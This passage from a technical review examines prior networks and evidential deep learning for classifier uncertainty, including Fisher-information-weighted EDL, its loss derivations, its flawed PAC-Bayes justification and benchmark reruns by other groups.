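| Forward KL (mutual information) | yes | 88.3 | 73.3 | – |
| Forward KL (differential entropy) | yes | 88.3 | 93.7 | – |
| Reverse KL (mutual information) | yes | 90.6 | 97.8 | 83.8 |
| Representation gap (mutual information) | yes | 94.4 | 99.0 | 94.5 |

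In the forward-KL rows, as with the noisy digits, mutual information does far worse than differential entropy. The lower accuracy of the KL-trained networks may be partly due to the optimiser, because Nandy and colleagues could train the two KL losses only with Adam, while the other CIFAR-10 networks used plain gradient descent. On CIFAR-100, where every method used Adam, reverse KL reached an accuracy of 71.1% against 72.3% for an ordinary network, but it was clearly worse at flagging its own errors, with an AUROC of 79.3% against 86.8%.

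Most of prior networks' advantage over ensembles appears to come from the extra training images. Outlier exposure beats the ensemble by about as much as the reverse-KL prior network does on CIFAR-10, and by considerably more on CIFAR-100. The papers by Malinin and Gales did not compare prior networks with any other method trained on the same data, so the better results against dropout and ensembles are weak evidence for the Dirichlet output itself.

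The binary classifier and the reverse-KL network should perform alike if the network's precision is a rescaled in-or-out detector. On the CIFAR-100 task they nearly do, at 84.8% and 83.8%. Nandy and colleagues compared them on five OOD test sets with each of two classifiers, and the binary classifier scored higher in nine of the ten cases. The exception was a set of textures with the CIFAR-100 classifier, where the binary classifier scored 65.4% and the reverse-KL network 76.9%.

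The representation-gap network did better than both on CIFAR-100, mostly because it raised the logits on training inputs. The shape that gives the method its name, with probability concentrated at the corners, contributed little. When λ_out was set to 0 instead of the negative value that produces this shape, the AUROC was still 93.6%, compared with 94.5% for the full method.

The shape matters more for telling OOD inputs from the classifier's own mistakes. Nandy and colleagues plotted each image by its highest class probability and its differential entropy, fitted a bell-shaped distribution to each group, and measured the KL divergence between the distributions for misclassified and OOD images. On the same CIFAR-100 task, this divergence was 1.8 after training with reverse KL and 44.5 after training with their loss. It measures the distance between the two distributions rather than the share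 of images sorted correctly, so it cannot be compared directly with an AUROC.

### Choosing the OOD training set

All these methods require someone to decide in advance what unfamiliar inputs look like. *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning* (2023) notes that nobody knows the true OOD distribution or has samples from it, and that the standard solution is to use another real dataset instead. Nandy and colleagues found real images both more practical and more effective than generated ones.

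How closely the OOD training set must represent real OOD data depends on the task. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the 100 varied classes of CIFAR-100 cover much of what a photograph can show, and every method that trained on them as OOD data detected TinyImageNet images well. The ten classes of CIFAR-10 cover much less. When they were the OOD training set for a CIFAR-100 classifier, the AUROC of reverse KL against TinyImageNet was 14 points lower than for the CIFAR-10 classifier, although the harder classification task may partly explain the drop.

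Each paper chooses its own OOD training set, which makes results harder to compare across papers. *Posterior Network* (2020) used uniform random noise as the OOD training set for prior networks, on the grounds that the actual test data would give them an unfair advantage. It also included one reverse-KL network for MNIST that used FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, for OOD training. Noise is fair in that it reveals nothing about the test data, but it looks very different from any photograph. By the formula for ρ, a network can learn to give noise a flat Dirichlet and still get no training signal to lower S for a realistic image of an unknown object.

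According to a more recent survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), how well prior networks work still depends mainly on how well the chosen outliers represent the OOD inputs met in use. Ulmer and colleagues therefore sort the field by whether a method needs OOD data during training. The evidential loss of Sensoy and colleagues, published in the same year as the first prior network, does not need OOD data.

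## Evidential deep learning: network outputs as evidence for each class

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, used only labelled examples to train a network to output a Dirichlet distribution. They treated the network's outputs as amounts of evidence for the classes, whereas Malinin and Gales set a target Dirichlet for each input. Their loss is an ordinary prediction error averaged over the Dirichlet, plus a penalty on evidence for the wrong classes.

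### Belief masses and the Dirichlet

The idea of evidence comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, a generalisation of Bayesian probability. Probability theory assigns a number to each single outcome, and the numbers must sum to 1. Dempster–Shafer theory also allows belief mass on sets of outcomes. Mass on the set {cat, dog} supports the claim that the animal is one of the two without favouring either, and mass on the set of all possible outcomes represents ignorance about which outcome is true.

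Subjective logic connects these masses to Dirichlet distributions. Sensoy and colleagues use a simple version with K + 1 masses: a belief mass bₖ for each class and an uncertainty mass u for the set of all classes. The masses are non-negative and sum to 1. This version cannot assign mass to a group such as {cat, dog}, but *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a later network that can.

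The masses follow from the evidence eₖ for each class:

bₖ = eₖ / S and u = K / S, with S = Σₖ (eₖ + 1)

The corresponding Dirichlet has αₖ = eₖ + 1, so S is its precision and u is the vacuity. The Dirichlet can also be calculated from the beliefs and uncertainty, as Sensoy and colleagues show with a ten-class example. Suppose the belief is 0.8 in class 1 and 0 in every other class, and the uncertainty is 0.2. Then S = K / u = 10 / 0.2 = 50, and the evidence for class 1 is 50 × 0.8 = 40. The Dirichlet therefore has α₁ = 41, and its other nine parameters equal 1.

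Its mean for class 1 is 41/50 = 0.82, slightly more than the belief of 0.8, because the mean divides the uncertainty mass equally among the classes:

αₖ / S = bₖ + u / K

Chen, Gao and Xu (2024), in *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning*, point out that subjective logic doesn't require the number 1 in eₖ + 1. It allows any constant, called the prior weight, in place of K, and this weight can be divided unequally among the classes in shares called base rates. Setting the prior weight to K makes the effect of a unit of evidence on uncertainty depend on the number of classes. Reaching an uncertainty of 0.2 takes 40 units of evidence with ten classes but 400 with a hundred.

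The uncertainty mass depends only on the total evidence, so it does not measure conflict between classes. In the ten-class problem, u = 0.2 whether one class has forty units of evidence or two classes have twenty each. Gao and colleagues describe a separate measure, dissonance, for uncertainty that comes from conflicting evidence.

A classifier needs little architectural change to become an evidential network. Sensoy and colleagues replaced the softmax with a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. (It also blocks the training signal wherever it outputs 0, a problem that later work took up.) Because evidence cannot be negative, every alpha is at least 1 and the flat Dirichlet is the widest one available. The network therefore cannot produce the corner-heavy distributions that prior networks trained with forward KL produced on ambiguous inputs.

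### Three candidate losses

A label specifies a class, while the network outputs a distribution over class probabilities, so the loss has to average over that distribution. Sensoy and colleagues considered three ways to do this. Let y be the correct class, and let yₖ be 1 for that class and 0 for the others.

The marginal-likelihood loss averages the probability of the correct class over the Dirichlet and then takes the negative logarithm:

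−ln E[p_y] = ln S − ln α_y

This is the usual cross-entropy applied to the Dirichlet's mean. The expected cross-entropy reverses the order, taking the logarithm first and then the average:

E[−ln p_y] = ψ(S) − ψ(α_y)

The expected squared error averages the squared distance between the label and the class probabilities:

E[Σₖ (yₖ − pₖ)²] = Σₖ (yₖ − p̄ₖ)² + Σₖ p̄ₖ(1 − p̄ₖ) / (S + 1)

The right-hand side follows because the average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance. The first sum is the error of the mean prediction, and the second is the variance of the Dirichlet.

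For three classes with α = (5, 2, 1), the evidence is (4, 1, 0), S is 8, the belief masses are (0.5, 0.125, 0) and the uncertainty is 0.375. If class 1 is correct, the marginal-likelihood loss is ln(8/5) = 0.470, the expected cross-entropy is ψ(8) − ψ(5) = 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 = 0.510, and the expected squared error is 0.278.

| | Class 1 (correct) | Class 2 | Class 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probability | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 1 |
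| Squared error of the mean | 0.1406 | 0.0625 | 0.0156 | 0.2188 |
| Variance | 0.0260 | 0.0208 | 0.0122 | 0.0590 |

Sensoy and colleagues chose the squared error because the other two losses produced excessively high belief masses and less stable results in their trials. They left the theoretical reasons to future work. Part of the explanation may be that the squared error levels off faster than the marginal-likelihood loss as evidence grows. In the ten-class example, with 40 units of evidence for the correct class and none for the others, the marginal-likelihood loss is 0.198 and the expected squared error is 0.042. With 400 units, they are 0.022 and 0.0006. At that point, further evidence can reduce the marginal-likelihood loss by about 35 times as much as the squared error.

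They also proved three properties of the squared error. First, the variance for every class is smaller than the squared error of the mean, as the table illustrates, and they interpret this as giving priority to fitting the data. Second, adding evidence for the correct class always reduces the error part. Third, removing evidence from the wrong class with the most evidence also always reduces it. In the example, adding one unit for class 1 lowers the whole loss from 0.278 to 0.222, while removing the single unit for class 2 instead lowers it to 0.179.

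### The penalty on misleading evidence

These properties describe one input at a time, but a network shares its weights across all inputs. Sensoy and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to treat a large circle as evidence for the digit 0. Some sixes contain the same circle. If there are only a few of them, weakening the response to circles costs more on the zeros than it gains on the sixes, so some evidence for the wrong digit remains. They wanted the total evidence to shrink to zero for any input that the network cannot classify correctly, and added a penalty for this purpose:

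λₜ · KL(Dir(α̃) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1))

Here α̃ is the network's α with the parameter of the correct class replaced by 1. In the worked example α̃ = (1, 2, 1), and the penalty before weighting is

ln[Γ(4) / (Γ(3)Γ(2))] + (2 − 1)[ψ(2) − ψ(4)] = ln 3 − 5/6 = 0.265

This is a reverse KL divergence, but it applies to ordinary training inputs and only to the part of the output that supports wrong classes.

Without the replacement, the penalty would be KL(Dir(5, 2, 1) ‖ Dir(1, 1, 1)) = 1.023. Most of it would come from evidence for the correct class, so reducing it would mean unlearning correct answers. Masking the correct class removes its evidence from the penalty, which is then zero when the network has no evidence for any other class.

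The weight λₜ is min(1, t/10), where t is the number of the training epoch (one pass through the training data). At t = 2 the example's total loss is 0.278 + 0.2 × 0.265 = 0.331, and from t = 10 onwards it is 0.543. Increasing the weight gradually is called annealing. Early in training the network misclassifies many inputs, and a full-strength penalty could push their outputs to the flat Dirichlet before the network has learned to classify them correctly.

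### How much evidence the loss asks for

Because the penalty masks the correct class, it does not limit the evidence for that class. If all inputs like x have the same label, both parts of the squared error keep falling as evidence for that label grows. Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, identify this as a basic flaw, because the network can lower its loss by inflating its features and weights. The loss of the reverse-KL prior network, by contrast, has its minimum at a finite precision, S = β + K.

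Conflicting labels lead to a different result. When a share πₖ of the labels belongs to class k, the average squared-error loss is

Σₖ (p̄ₖ − πₖ)² + Σₖ p̄ₖ(1 − p̄ₖ) / (S + 1) + constant

Without the penalty, this has its minimum at p̄ = π with infinite S. The penalty moves the minimum because each class is wrong for some of the labels, and evidence for it is penalised on those labels. For two classes and λₜ = 1, minimising the total numerically gives these solutions, shown beside the vacuity of an ideal reverse-KL prior network with β = 100.

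| Label shares | Evidential minimum | Vacuity | Vacuity, reverse-KL prior network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | evidence for class 1 grows without limit | approaches 0 | 0.02 |
| 90/10 | about Dir(5.4, 1) | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| 60/40 | about Dir(1.36, 1) | 0.85 | 0.02 |

An input whose labels split 60/40 therefore receives almost no evidence, even if the training set contains thousands like it. Its output is close to the one meant for an unknown input, rather than the narrow Dirichlet that Malinin and Gales wanted for ambiguous inputs. The predicted mean for the majority class is also 0.58 instead of 0.6. Repeating every training example ten times would not change these solutions, since they depend only on the proportions of the labels.

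*Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning* found the same pattern in 90 trained LeNets, small image-recognition networks from the 1990s. They were trained on MNIST digits with the marginal-likelihood loss and the penalty. For each digit, the paper compared the network's uncertainty with its recall, the share of that digit's images classified correctly. The correlation was −0.998, so digits that were misclassified more often had less evidence. For prior networks trained with handwritten letters as OOD data, the correlation was only −0.40.

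### The 2018 experiments

Sensoy and colleagues took their experimental design from *Multiplicative Normalizing Flows for Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (Louizos and Welling, 2017). They trained LeNets on MNIST and on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes: dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The CIFAR-10 network was larger, with 192 filters in each convolutional layer. The comparison included an ordinary network, dropout, a deep ensemble and three Bayesian networks, which learn a distribution over their weights. Test accuracies, in per cent, were as follows.

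| Method | MNIST | Five CIFAR-10 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.4 | 76 |
| MC dropout | 99.5 | 84 |
| Deep ensemble | 99.3 | 79 |
| Best Bayesian network (Louizos and Welling) | 99.3 | 84 |
| Evidential network | 99.3 | 83 |

The evidential network thus lost little or no accuracy, even though Sensoy and colleagues counted every prediction with zero evidence as an error. When they rejected predictions whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold, accuracy on the rest rose as they lowered the threshold, eventually reaching 100%.

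To test the networks on unfamiliar inputs, they gave the MNIST networks images of letters from the notMNIST dataset and gave the CIFAR networks images from the five classes left out of training. No prediction on these images can be correct, so the ideal output has maximum entropy. Of the methods compared, the evidential network had predictive entropies closest to the maximum on both datasets. In a single example, they rotated an image of the digit 1. The ordinary LeNet confidently classified it as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130, while the evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees. They also reported higher uncertainty on images altered by gradient-sign attacks.

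The entropy plots are weaker evidence than they look. Sensoy and colleagues computed entropy from the mean class probabilities to be fair to the other methods, so the OOD comparison didn't use vacuity or the Dirichlet's width. The plots also covered only unfamiliar images, so a network that was equally uncertain about everything would have done well on them, even though its AUROC for separating familiar from unfamiliar images would have been no better than chance.

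They did not compare their method with prior networks or test it on more than ten classes. They published no results for the two rejected losses or for the squared error without the penalty, so it is unclear how much the loss and the penalty each contributed to the high entropies. They also did not vary the size of the training set, which is the most direct way to check whether evidence grows with knowledge.

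### Far from the training data

Unlike a prior network's loss, the evidential loss has no term for OOD inputs. It is a sum over labelled training examples, so it does not directly constrain the output for any other input. Its penalty trains the network to assign little evidence to training inputs that are hard for it to classify. Ulmer and colleagues say the expectation behind this kind of training is that the Dirichlet will also be flatter for unknown inputs, but they warn that ordinary training does not encourage this behaviour.

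Whether the network outputs little evidence for an unfamiliar image depends on how it extrapolates. The last layer usually multiplies a vector of features by a matrix of weights. If an unfamiliar image produces large feature values, the layer can output a lot of evidence even though the image resembles none of the classes. Tang and colleagues suggest that this explains some very poor results on medical images. They trained a ResNet-18, a much deeper network than LeNet, to classify blood cells, and tested whether its uncertainty could detect images of other tissues and organs. The table gives the AUROC in per cent for this test and for a similar one with CIFAR-10.

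| Training set and OOD test set | Ordinary network | Ensemble of 5 | Original evidential method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 83.8 | 87.3 | 80.4 |
| CIFAR-10, Flowers | 80.9 | 84.1 | 82.2 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 72.7 | 84.3 | 82.6 |
| Blood cells, colorectal tissue | 45.1 | 44.0 | 31.3 |
| Blood cells, kidney cells | 55.5 | 59.7 | 43.0 |
| Blood cells, abdominal organs | 30.4 | 51.3 | 15.3 |

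An AUROC of 15.3% means that the evidential network was usually more certain about scans of abdominal organs than about the blood cells it had been trained on. The other two methods also did badly on the medical images, but the evidential network came last on all three sets. On CIFAR-10 it did worse than the ensemble on all three sets and better than the ordinary network on two. The networks were probably undertrained, since the ordinary one classified only 82.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 94.1% in the experiments of Nandy and colleagues. Better-trained networks might rank differently.

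Gao and colleagues likewise report that the original method is less confident near class boundaries but stays confident on OOD inputs. Two of its inventors, Sensoy and Kaplan, soon went back to training on unfamiliar examples. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Classifiers Using Generative Models* (2020), they and their colleagues generated these examples automatically instead of choosing a second dataset. Their system compresses a training image into a short code, adds noise to the code and decodes the result into a new image. It learns how much noise to add so that the altered code still resembles that of a real image, but the new image can be distinguished from real ones.

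## Weighting the evidence loss by Fisher information

The original evidential loss compares the network's output with a one-hot label, a list with a 1 for the annotated class and a 0 for every other class. Some handwritten 4s look like 9s, and a well-trained network should find some evidence for both digits in those images. But if the label is 4, the squared error and the penalty on misleading evidence both push the evidence for 9 towards zero. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued in *Uncertainty Estimation by Fisher Information-based Evidential Deep Learning* that this over-penalises plausible classes and makes the network underestimate data uncertainty.

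The I-EDL method weights each class's error using the Fisher information matrix of the Dirichlet distribution. A class's weight falls as the network's evidence for that class grows.

### The Fisher information of a Dirichlet

Fisher information measures how much a draw from a distribution reveals about that distribution's parameters. Here a draw is a list of class probabilities p, and the parameters are the alphas. The derivation starts from the logarithm of the density:

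ln Dir(p; α) = ln Γ(S) − Σₖ ln Γ(αₖ) + Σₖ (αₖ − 1) ln pₖ

Its derivative with respect to αᵢ is ψ(S) − ψ(αᵢ) + ln pᵢ. Differentiating again, with respect to αⱼ, removes ln pᵢ, so the second derivative is the same for every draw. The Fisher information is the average of minus this second derivative, and here the averaging changes nothing:

I(α)ᵢᵢ = ψ′(αᵢ) − ψ′(S)

I(α)ᵢⱼ = −ψ′(S) for i ≠ j

The trigamma function ψ′ is the derivative of the digamma function ψ. It decreases from 1.645 at α = 1 to 0.645 at 2 and 0.221 at 5, and is close to 1/α when α is large. A class with a lot of evidence therefore has little Fisher information, which means one more unit of evidence barely changes the distribution. For the three-class output Dir(5, 2, 1), where S = 8 and ψ′(8) = 0.133, the diagonal entries of the Fisher information matrix are 0.088, 0.512 and 1.512, and every other entry is −0.133.

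### From equal-variance labels to a weighted error

A squared error can be derived by assuming that the label y is drawn from a Gaussian centred on p, with the same variance σ² for every class. The negative log-likelihood of y is then the squared distance between y and p, divided by 2σ², plus a constant. Averaging the squared distance over the Dirichlet gives the original evidential loss without its penalty.

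Deng and colleagues replaced the equal variances with a covariance matrix that depends on the evidence:

y ~ N(p, σ² I(α)⁻¹)

Because the matrix is inverted, classes with more evidence get a larger variance. The idea is that a label can then be wrong about a well-supported class without forcing the network to give up its evidence. Multiplied by 2σ², the negative log-likelihood is now

(y − p)ᵀ I(α) (y − p) − σ² ln |I(α)| + constant

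where |I(α)| is the determinant of the Fisher matrix. With equal variances the determinant is constant and drops out, but here it depends on the network's output and has to stay in the loss.

The first term simplifies. Since y and p both sum to 1, the entries of y − p sum to 0, which cancels every −ψ′(S) in the matrix. Averaging over the Dirichlet leaves the original squared error with one weight per class:

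Σₖ ψ′(αₖ) · [(yₖ − p̄ₖ)² + p̄ₖ(1 − p̄ₖ) / (S + 1)]

The full objective adds the log-determinant term with weight λ₁, which plays the part of σ², and the penalty of Sensoy and colleagues with weight λ₂:

weighted error − λ₁ ln |I(α)| + λ₂ KL(Dir(α̃) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1))

As before, α̃ is α with the parameter of the correct class set to 1.

### What the weights change

The output Dir(5, 2, 1), with class 1 correct, had an expected squared error of 0.278. The weights change each class's contribution to this error as follows.

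| | Class 1 (correct) | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Squared error plus variance | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.028 |
| Share of the original loss | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight ψ′(αₖ) | 0.221 | 0.645 | 1.645 |
| Weighted error | 0.037 | 0.054 | 0.046 |
| Share of the weighted loss | 27% | 39% | 34% |

Most of the loss now comes from the classes with little evidence, and the share from class 2, the plausible rival, has gone up. This higher share does not itself conflict with Deng and colleagues' aim, because training depends on how the loss changes with the evidence. Removing the single unit of evidence for class 2 lowers the original error but raises the weighted error slightly, from 0.136 to 0.141. On its own, the weighted error therefore discourages the network from removing this evidence.

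The other terms in the objective undo the protection. With λ₁ = 0.005 and the penalty at full strength, removing the unit lowers the total from 0.420 to 0.154, mostly because the penalty falls from 0.265 to 0. Chen and colleagues object to this penalty in general because it pushes the evidence for all wrong classes towards zero on every training input, including a badly written 3 that resembles an 8. I-EDL is meant to fix the problem through the squared error, but it keeps the penalty, which causes much of the problem.

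Deng and colleagues also describe the Fisher matrix as a kind of ground-truth distribution that supplements the single label. This seems too generous, because the matrix is computed entirely from the network's own alphas and so contains no outside information about the true class probabilities.

### Inflated evidence and the log-determinant

A network can lower the weighted error without improving its predictions by multiplying every alpha by the same number greater than 1, which shrinks all the weights but leaves the mean unchanged. For large alphas, the weighted error is roughly (1/p̄_y − 1) / S, where y is the correct class, so it goes to zero as S grows, whatever the mean. The log-determinant term counteracts this because −ln |I(α)| increases with S, roughly as (K + 1) ln S when the mean is fixed. The next table shows the example with every alpha multiplied by ten.

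| | Dir(5, 2, 1) | Dir(50, 20, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Original squared-error loss | 0.278 | 0.225 |
| Weighted error | 0.136 | 0.008 |
| −ln \|I(α)\| | 3.65 | 13.51 |
| Weighted error − λ₁ ln \|I(α)\|, λ₁ = 0.05 | 0.319 | 0.684 |
| Weighted error − λ₁ ln \|I(α)\|, λ₁ = 0.005 | 0.155 | 0.076 |

Deng and colleagues chose these two values of λ₁ for CIFAR-10 and MNIST. In this example, inflation raises the loss at the larger value but still lowers it at the smaller one. At any positive λ₁, inflation eventually stops lowering the loss, because a logarithm grows without limit and the weighted error cannot fall below zero.

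The incentive to inflate the evidence is strongest when the prediction is wrong. If class 3 is correct, the same tenfold inflation cuts the weighted error from 1.43 to 0.09, a larger reduction than the increase from the log-determinant term, even at λ₁ = 0.05. This happens because the Gaussian model treats labels as noisier when there is more evidence, so increasing the evidence makes a surprising label less surprising. The inherited penalty must then hold the evidence down, which in this example it does only when its weight is above about 0.27. In the published algorithm, that weight rises in proportion to the number of epochs and reaches 1 at the end of the schedule, so the penalty would be too weak to prevent the inflation for roughly the first quarter of training.

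The log-determinant also makes the network underconfident when the labels are unanimous and the prediction is right. The original loss lets the evidence for the correct class grow without limit, whereas the log-determinant keeps it finite. For ten classes with λ₁ = 0.05, minimising the I-EDL objective numerically, with the nine wrong classes treated alike, gives about Dir(15, 1, …, 1). The correct class then has a mean probability of only 0.63, and the vacuity is 0.42, even if the training set contains thousands of identical, clearly labelled inputs. A smaller λ₁ reduces the underconfidence; at λ₁ = 0.005, the mean probability is nearly 0.9.

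### The PAC-Bayes justification

Deng and colleagues justify the penalty with a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of theorem that limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. It concerns a distribution over the network's weights w. Someone chooses a prior π(w) before seeing the data, and training turns it into a posterior ρ(w). For any λ > 0 and any δ between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all posteriors at once:

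E_ρ[true loss] ≤ E_ρ[training loss] + (1/λ) · [KL(ρ ‖ π) + ln(1/δ) + Ψ]

The term Ψ measures how much the true and training losses tend to differ for networks drawn from the prior, averaged over possible training sets of the same size. The theorem itself is standard and correct.

I-EDL does not meet the conditions of the PAC-Bayesian bound. Deng and colleagues replace the posterior over weights with the network's output Dir(α) for a single input, which is a distribution over class probabilities. They replace the prior π with a Dirichlet that has a large parameter β for the correct class and 1 for every other class. This Dirichlet changes from one example to the next and depends on the label, which is part of the data. The bound's proof applies Markov's inequality to an average over possible training sets with π held fixed, so it fails when π changes with the training set.

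Deng and colleagues also simplify the KL term by setting the correct class's parameter to 1 in both Dirichlets, which breaks the link between the bound and the loss. The result is exactly the penalty that Sensoy and colleagues proposed in 2018. For Dir(5, 2, 1) and β = 100, the simplification reduces the term from 42.9 to 0.265. The original term is almost the same as the reverse-KL loss of a prior network and would have pulled the evidence for the correct class up to a finite target, but the penalty ignores that class. I-EDL therefore has no generalisation guarantee, and the case for it has to rest on experiments.

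### Results against plain evidential learning

Deng and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST five times. They also trained VGG16, a 16-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 five times. To detect OOD images, they scored each image by its precision S and counted the familiar images as the positive group. The OOD sets included KMNIST, which contains handwritten Japanese characters. The table gives results in per cent for I-EDL and the original method, here called plain EDL.

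| Test | Plain EDL | I-EDL |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 83.6 | 89.2 |
| CIFAR-10, AUPR for correct predictions | 97.9 | 98.7 |
| MNIST against KMNIST, AUPR | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| MNIST against FashionMNIST, AUPR | 98.1 | 98.9 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN, AUPR | 79.1 | 83.0 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, AUPR | 84.2 | 84.8 |

Accuracy improves the most. This also accounts for much of the gain in the second row, because correct predictions are the positive group there, so the chance level equals the accuracy. On SVHN the standard deviations over five runs were 3.7 points for plain EDL and 2.2 for I-EDL, so the size of the gain there is uncertain. On CIFAR-100 the gain is about one standard deviation.

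The few-shot experiments, in which a model learns new classes from a handful of examples, gave clearer differences. Deng and colleagues passed images from mini-ImageNet, a set of 100 object classes, through a large pretrained network and trained only a single new layer on its features. The OOD images were photographs of birds from another dataset. Each figure below is an average over 10,000 randomly drawn tasks.

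| Classes | Examples per class | Accuracy, plain EDL | Accuracy, I-EDL | OOD AUPR, plain EDL | OOD AUPR, I-EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 65.4 | 74.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 80.4 | 82.0 | 76.5 | 82.5 |
| 5 | 20 | 85.5 | 88.1 | 79.8 | 85.4 |
| 10 | 1 | 44.6 | 49.4 | 67.8 | 72.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 62.5 | 67.9 | 76.3 | 82.3 |
| 10 | 20 | 69.3 | 78.6 | 76.9 | 82.5 |

With so many tasks, the 95% confidence intervals extend no more than 0.3 points either side of each figure, much less than the OOD gains of 4 to 9 points. AUPR for identifying the classifier's correct predictions improved much less, by 1.4 and 2.3 points with one example per class and by less than 0.2 points with twenty.

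An ablation tested the new terms separately and together on the task with five classes and five examples per class. The log-determinant term alone raised the OOD AUPR from 76.5% to 79.7%, the weighted error alone raised it to 81.8%, and both together raised it to 82.5%. The weighted error therefore accounted for most of this gain, and the inflation it encourages did no visible harm here, perhaps because the penalty stayed on throughout. Accuracy rose from 80.4% to 81.8% with the log-determinant alone, 81.3% with the weighted error alone and 82.0% with both. The ablation did not include simpler weights that also fall with evidence, such as 1/αₖ, so it is unclear whether the Fisher matrix helps beyond making the weights fall in this way.

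Label smoothing addresses the criticism of one-hot labels more directly, by moving a little of the label's weight from the annotated class to the others. Using entropy as its score, it reached an OOD AUPR of 73.0% with five classes and one example per class, close to I-EDL's 74.8%. With 20 examples per class, the gap grew to 10 points. However, label smoothing spreads the weight evenly over all the wrong classes, so it cannot single out the plausible ones.

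In the test closest to the original complaint, Deng and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to CIFAR-10 test images and checked whether uncertainty separated the noisy images from the clean ones. I-EDL beat the next-best method by more than 11% on every uncertainty measure. For five images of a 4, they also showed that the estimated data uncertainty ranged from 0.14 to 0.72 with plain EDL and from 0.47 to 1.54 with I-EDL. Neither result shows directly that the network keeps evidence for the right alternative, such as 9. Testing that would require labels from several annotators, or inputs with known class probabilities.

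The new term's weight, λ₁, also needs tuning. Deng and colleagues chose it by grid search, and the values for the few-shot tasks ranged from 0.005 to 0.1. OOD detection worked best at around 0.01 and accuracy was highest at around 0.001, so they settled on compromises.

### Reruns by other groups

Other groups have reached much higher accuracy with plain EDL on CIFAR-10 than the 83.6% in the 2023 comparison. Chen and colleagues reached 88.5% with the penalty, which is within a point of I-EDL's 89.2%, and 90.2% without it, which is higher than I-EDL. The training recipes may differ, but most of I-EDL's gain in accuracy may therefore reflect a weak baseline.

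In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) trained both methods themselves, five times each. The table shows accuracy and AUROC in per cent. Mutual information is the score used to detect OOD images, and the highest class probability is the score used to detect errors.

| Test | CIFAR-10, plain EDL | CIFAR-10, I-EDL | CIFAR-100, plain EDL | CIFAR-100, I-EDL |
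|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89.9 | 88.2 | 62.9 | 55.9 |
| Detecting errors | 89.7 | 90.4 | 84.9 | 86.1 |
| SVHN | 96.2 | 91.3 | 68.7 | 71.3 |
| FashionMNIST | 90.3 | 86.9 | 74.8 | 71.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 86.3 | 86.1 | 73.7 | 74.8 |
| Corrupted test images | 98.7 | 95.1 | 50.5 | 54.8 |

On CIFAR-10, plain EDL was more accurate than I-EDL and did at least as well on every OOD set, which reverses the ranking in the 2023 paper. On CIFAR-100, I-EDL was seven points less accurate but did better in three of the four OOD comparisons. I-EDL was slightly better at detecting errors on both datasets.

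However, Shen and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of 0.0001 for plain EDL and apparently 1 for I-EDL, in line with the settings they took from the 2023 paper. Since plain EDL does better on CIFAR-10 without the penalty, the near-zero weight may explain part of its lead. A fair test would tune the penalty for both methods, which neither Deng and colleagues nor Shen and colleagues did.

I-EDL did better than plain EDL in the blood-cell experiments of Tang and colleagues, where plain EDL had often been more certain about images of other organs than about the cells it was trained on. Accuracy rose from 82.7% to 89.7%, and the average AUROC over the three OOD sets rose from 29.9% to 50.8%, which is about chance. On scans of abdominal organs, the AUROC was still below chance, at 37.8%.

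Many later papers use I-EDL as a baseline, but their results often don't count as replications because they reuse published numbers or already trained networks. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) gives the same CIFAR-10 figures as the 2023 paper to the last digit. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) took all its baseline results from the original articles or from trained networks released by their creators.

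*GEM-FI* (Mohammed, Daneshfar and Liò, 2026) reports the Brier score on CIFAR-10, which the main 2023 results left out. This score measures the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the one-hot label, so lower is better. Multiplied by 100, it is 35.2 for I-EDL and 23.4 for plain EDL. Wrong predictions account for at most 21.6 of I-EDL's score, since they make up 10.8% of its predictions and each contributes at most 2 before scaling. The rest must come from correct predictions with probabilities well below 1, the kind of underconfidence that the log-determinant term produces at λ₁ = 0.05.

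### Theory and extensions

Shen and colleagues also proved that many evidential losses train the network to match a fixed target Dirichlet that does not depend on the amount of training data. The theorem does not cover I-EDL, because the proof drops a normalising term that is constant for the other losses but changes during training in I-EDL, where the label's covariance depends on the alphas. Shen and colleagues argue that their broader objection still applies, because I-EDL trains a single network and ignores uncertainty about its weights. If so, I-EDL would fit some other arbitrary target, though possibly a better one. I-EDL's objective supports them on one point, because repeating every training example leaves its minimum unchanged, as with the original evidential loss.

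*Weakly-Supervised Residual Evidential Learning for Multi-Instance Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) uses the loss unchanged for data in which one label covers a whole group of items, and repeats the argument that the weights avoid over-penalising some classes.

Mohammed and colleagues use Fisher information to weight whole output layers instead of classes. Their network has several evidential output layers, called heads, and a router that sets how much each head counts for a given input. For each head they compute the squared gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the logits, which measures how sensitive the head's prediction is. This quantity replaces the Dirichlet's Fisher matrix and is simpler. During training, one term penalises reliance on sensitive heads and another shifts the router's weight towards stable ones.

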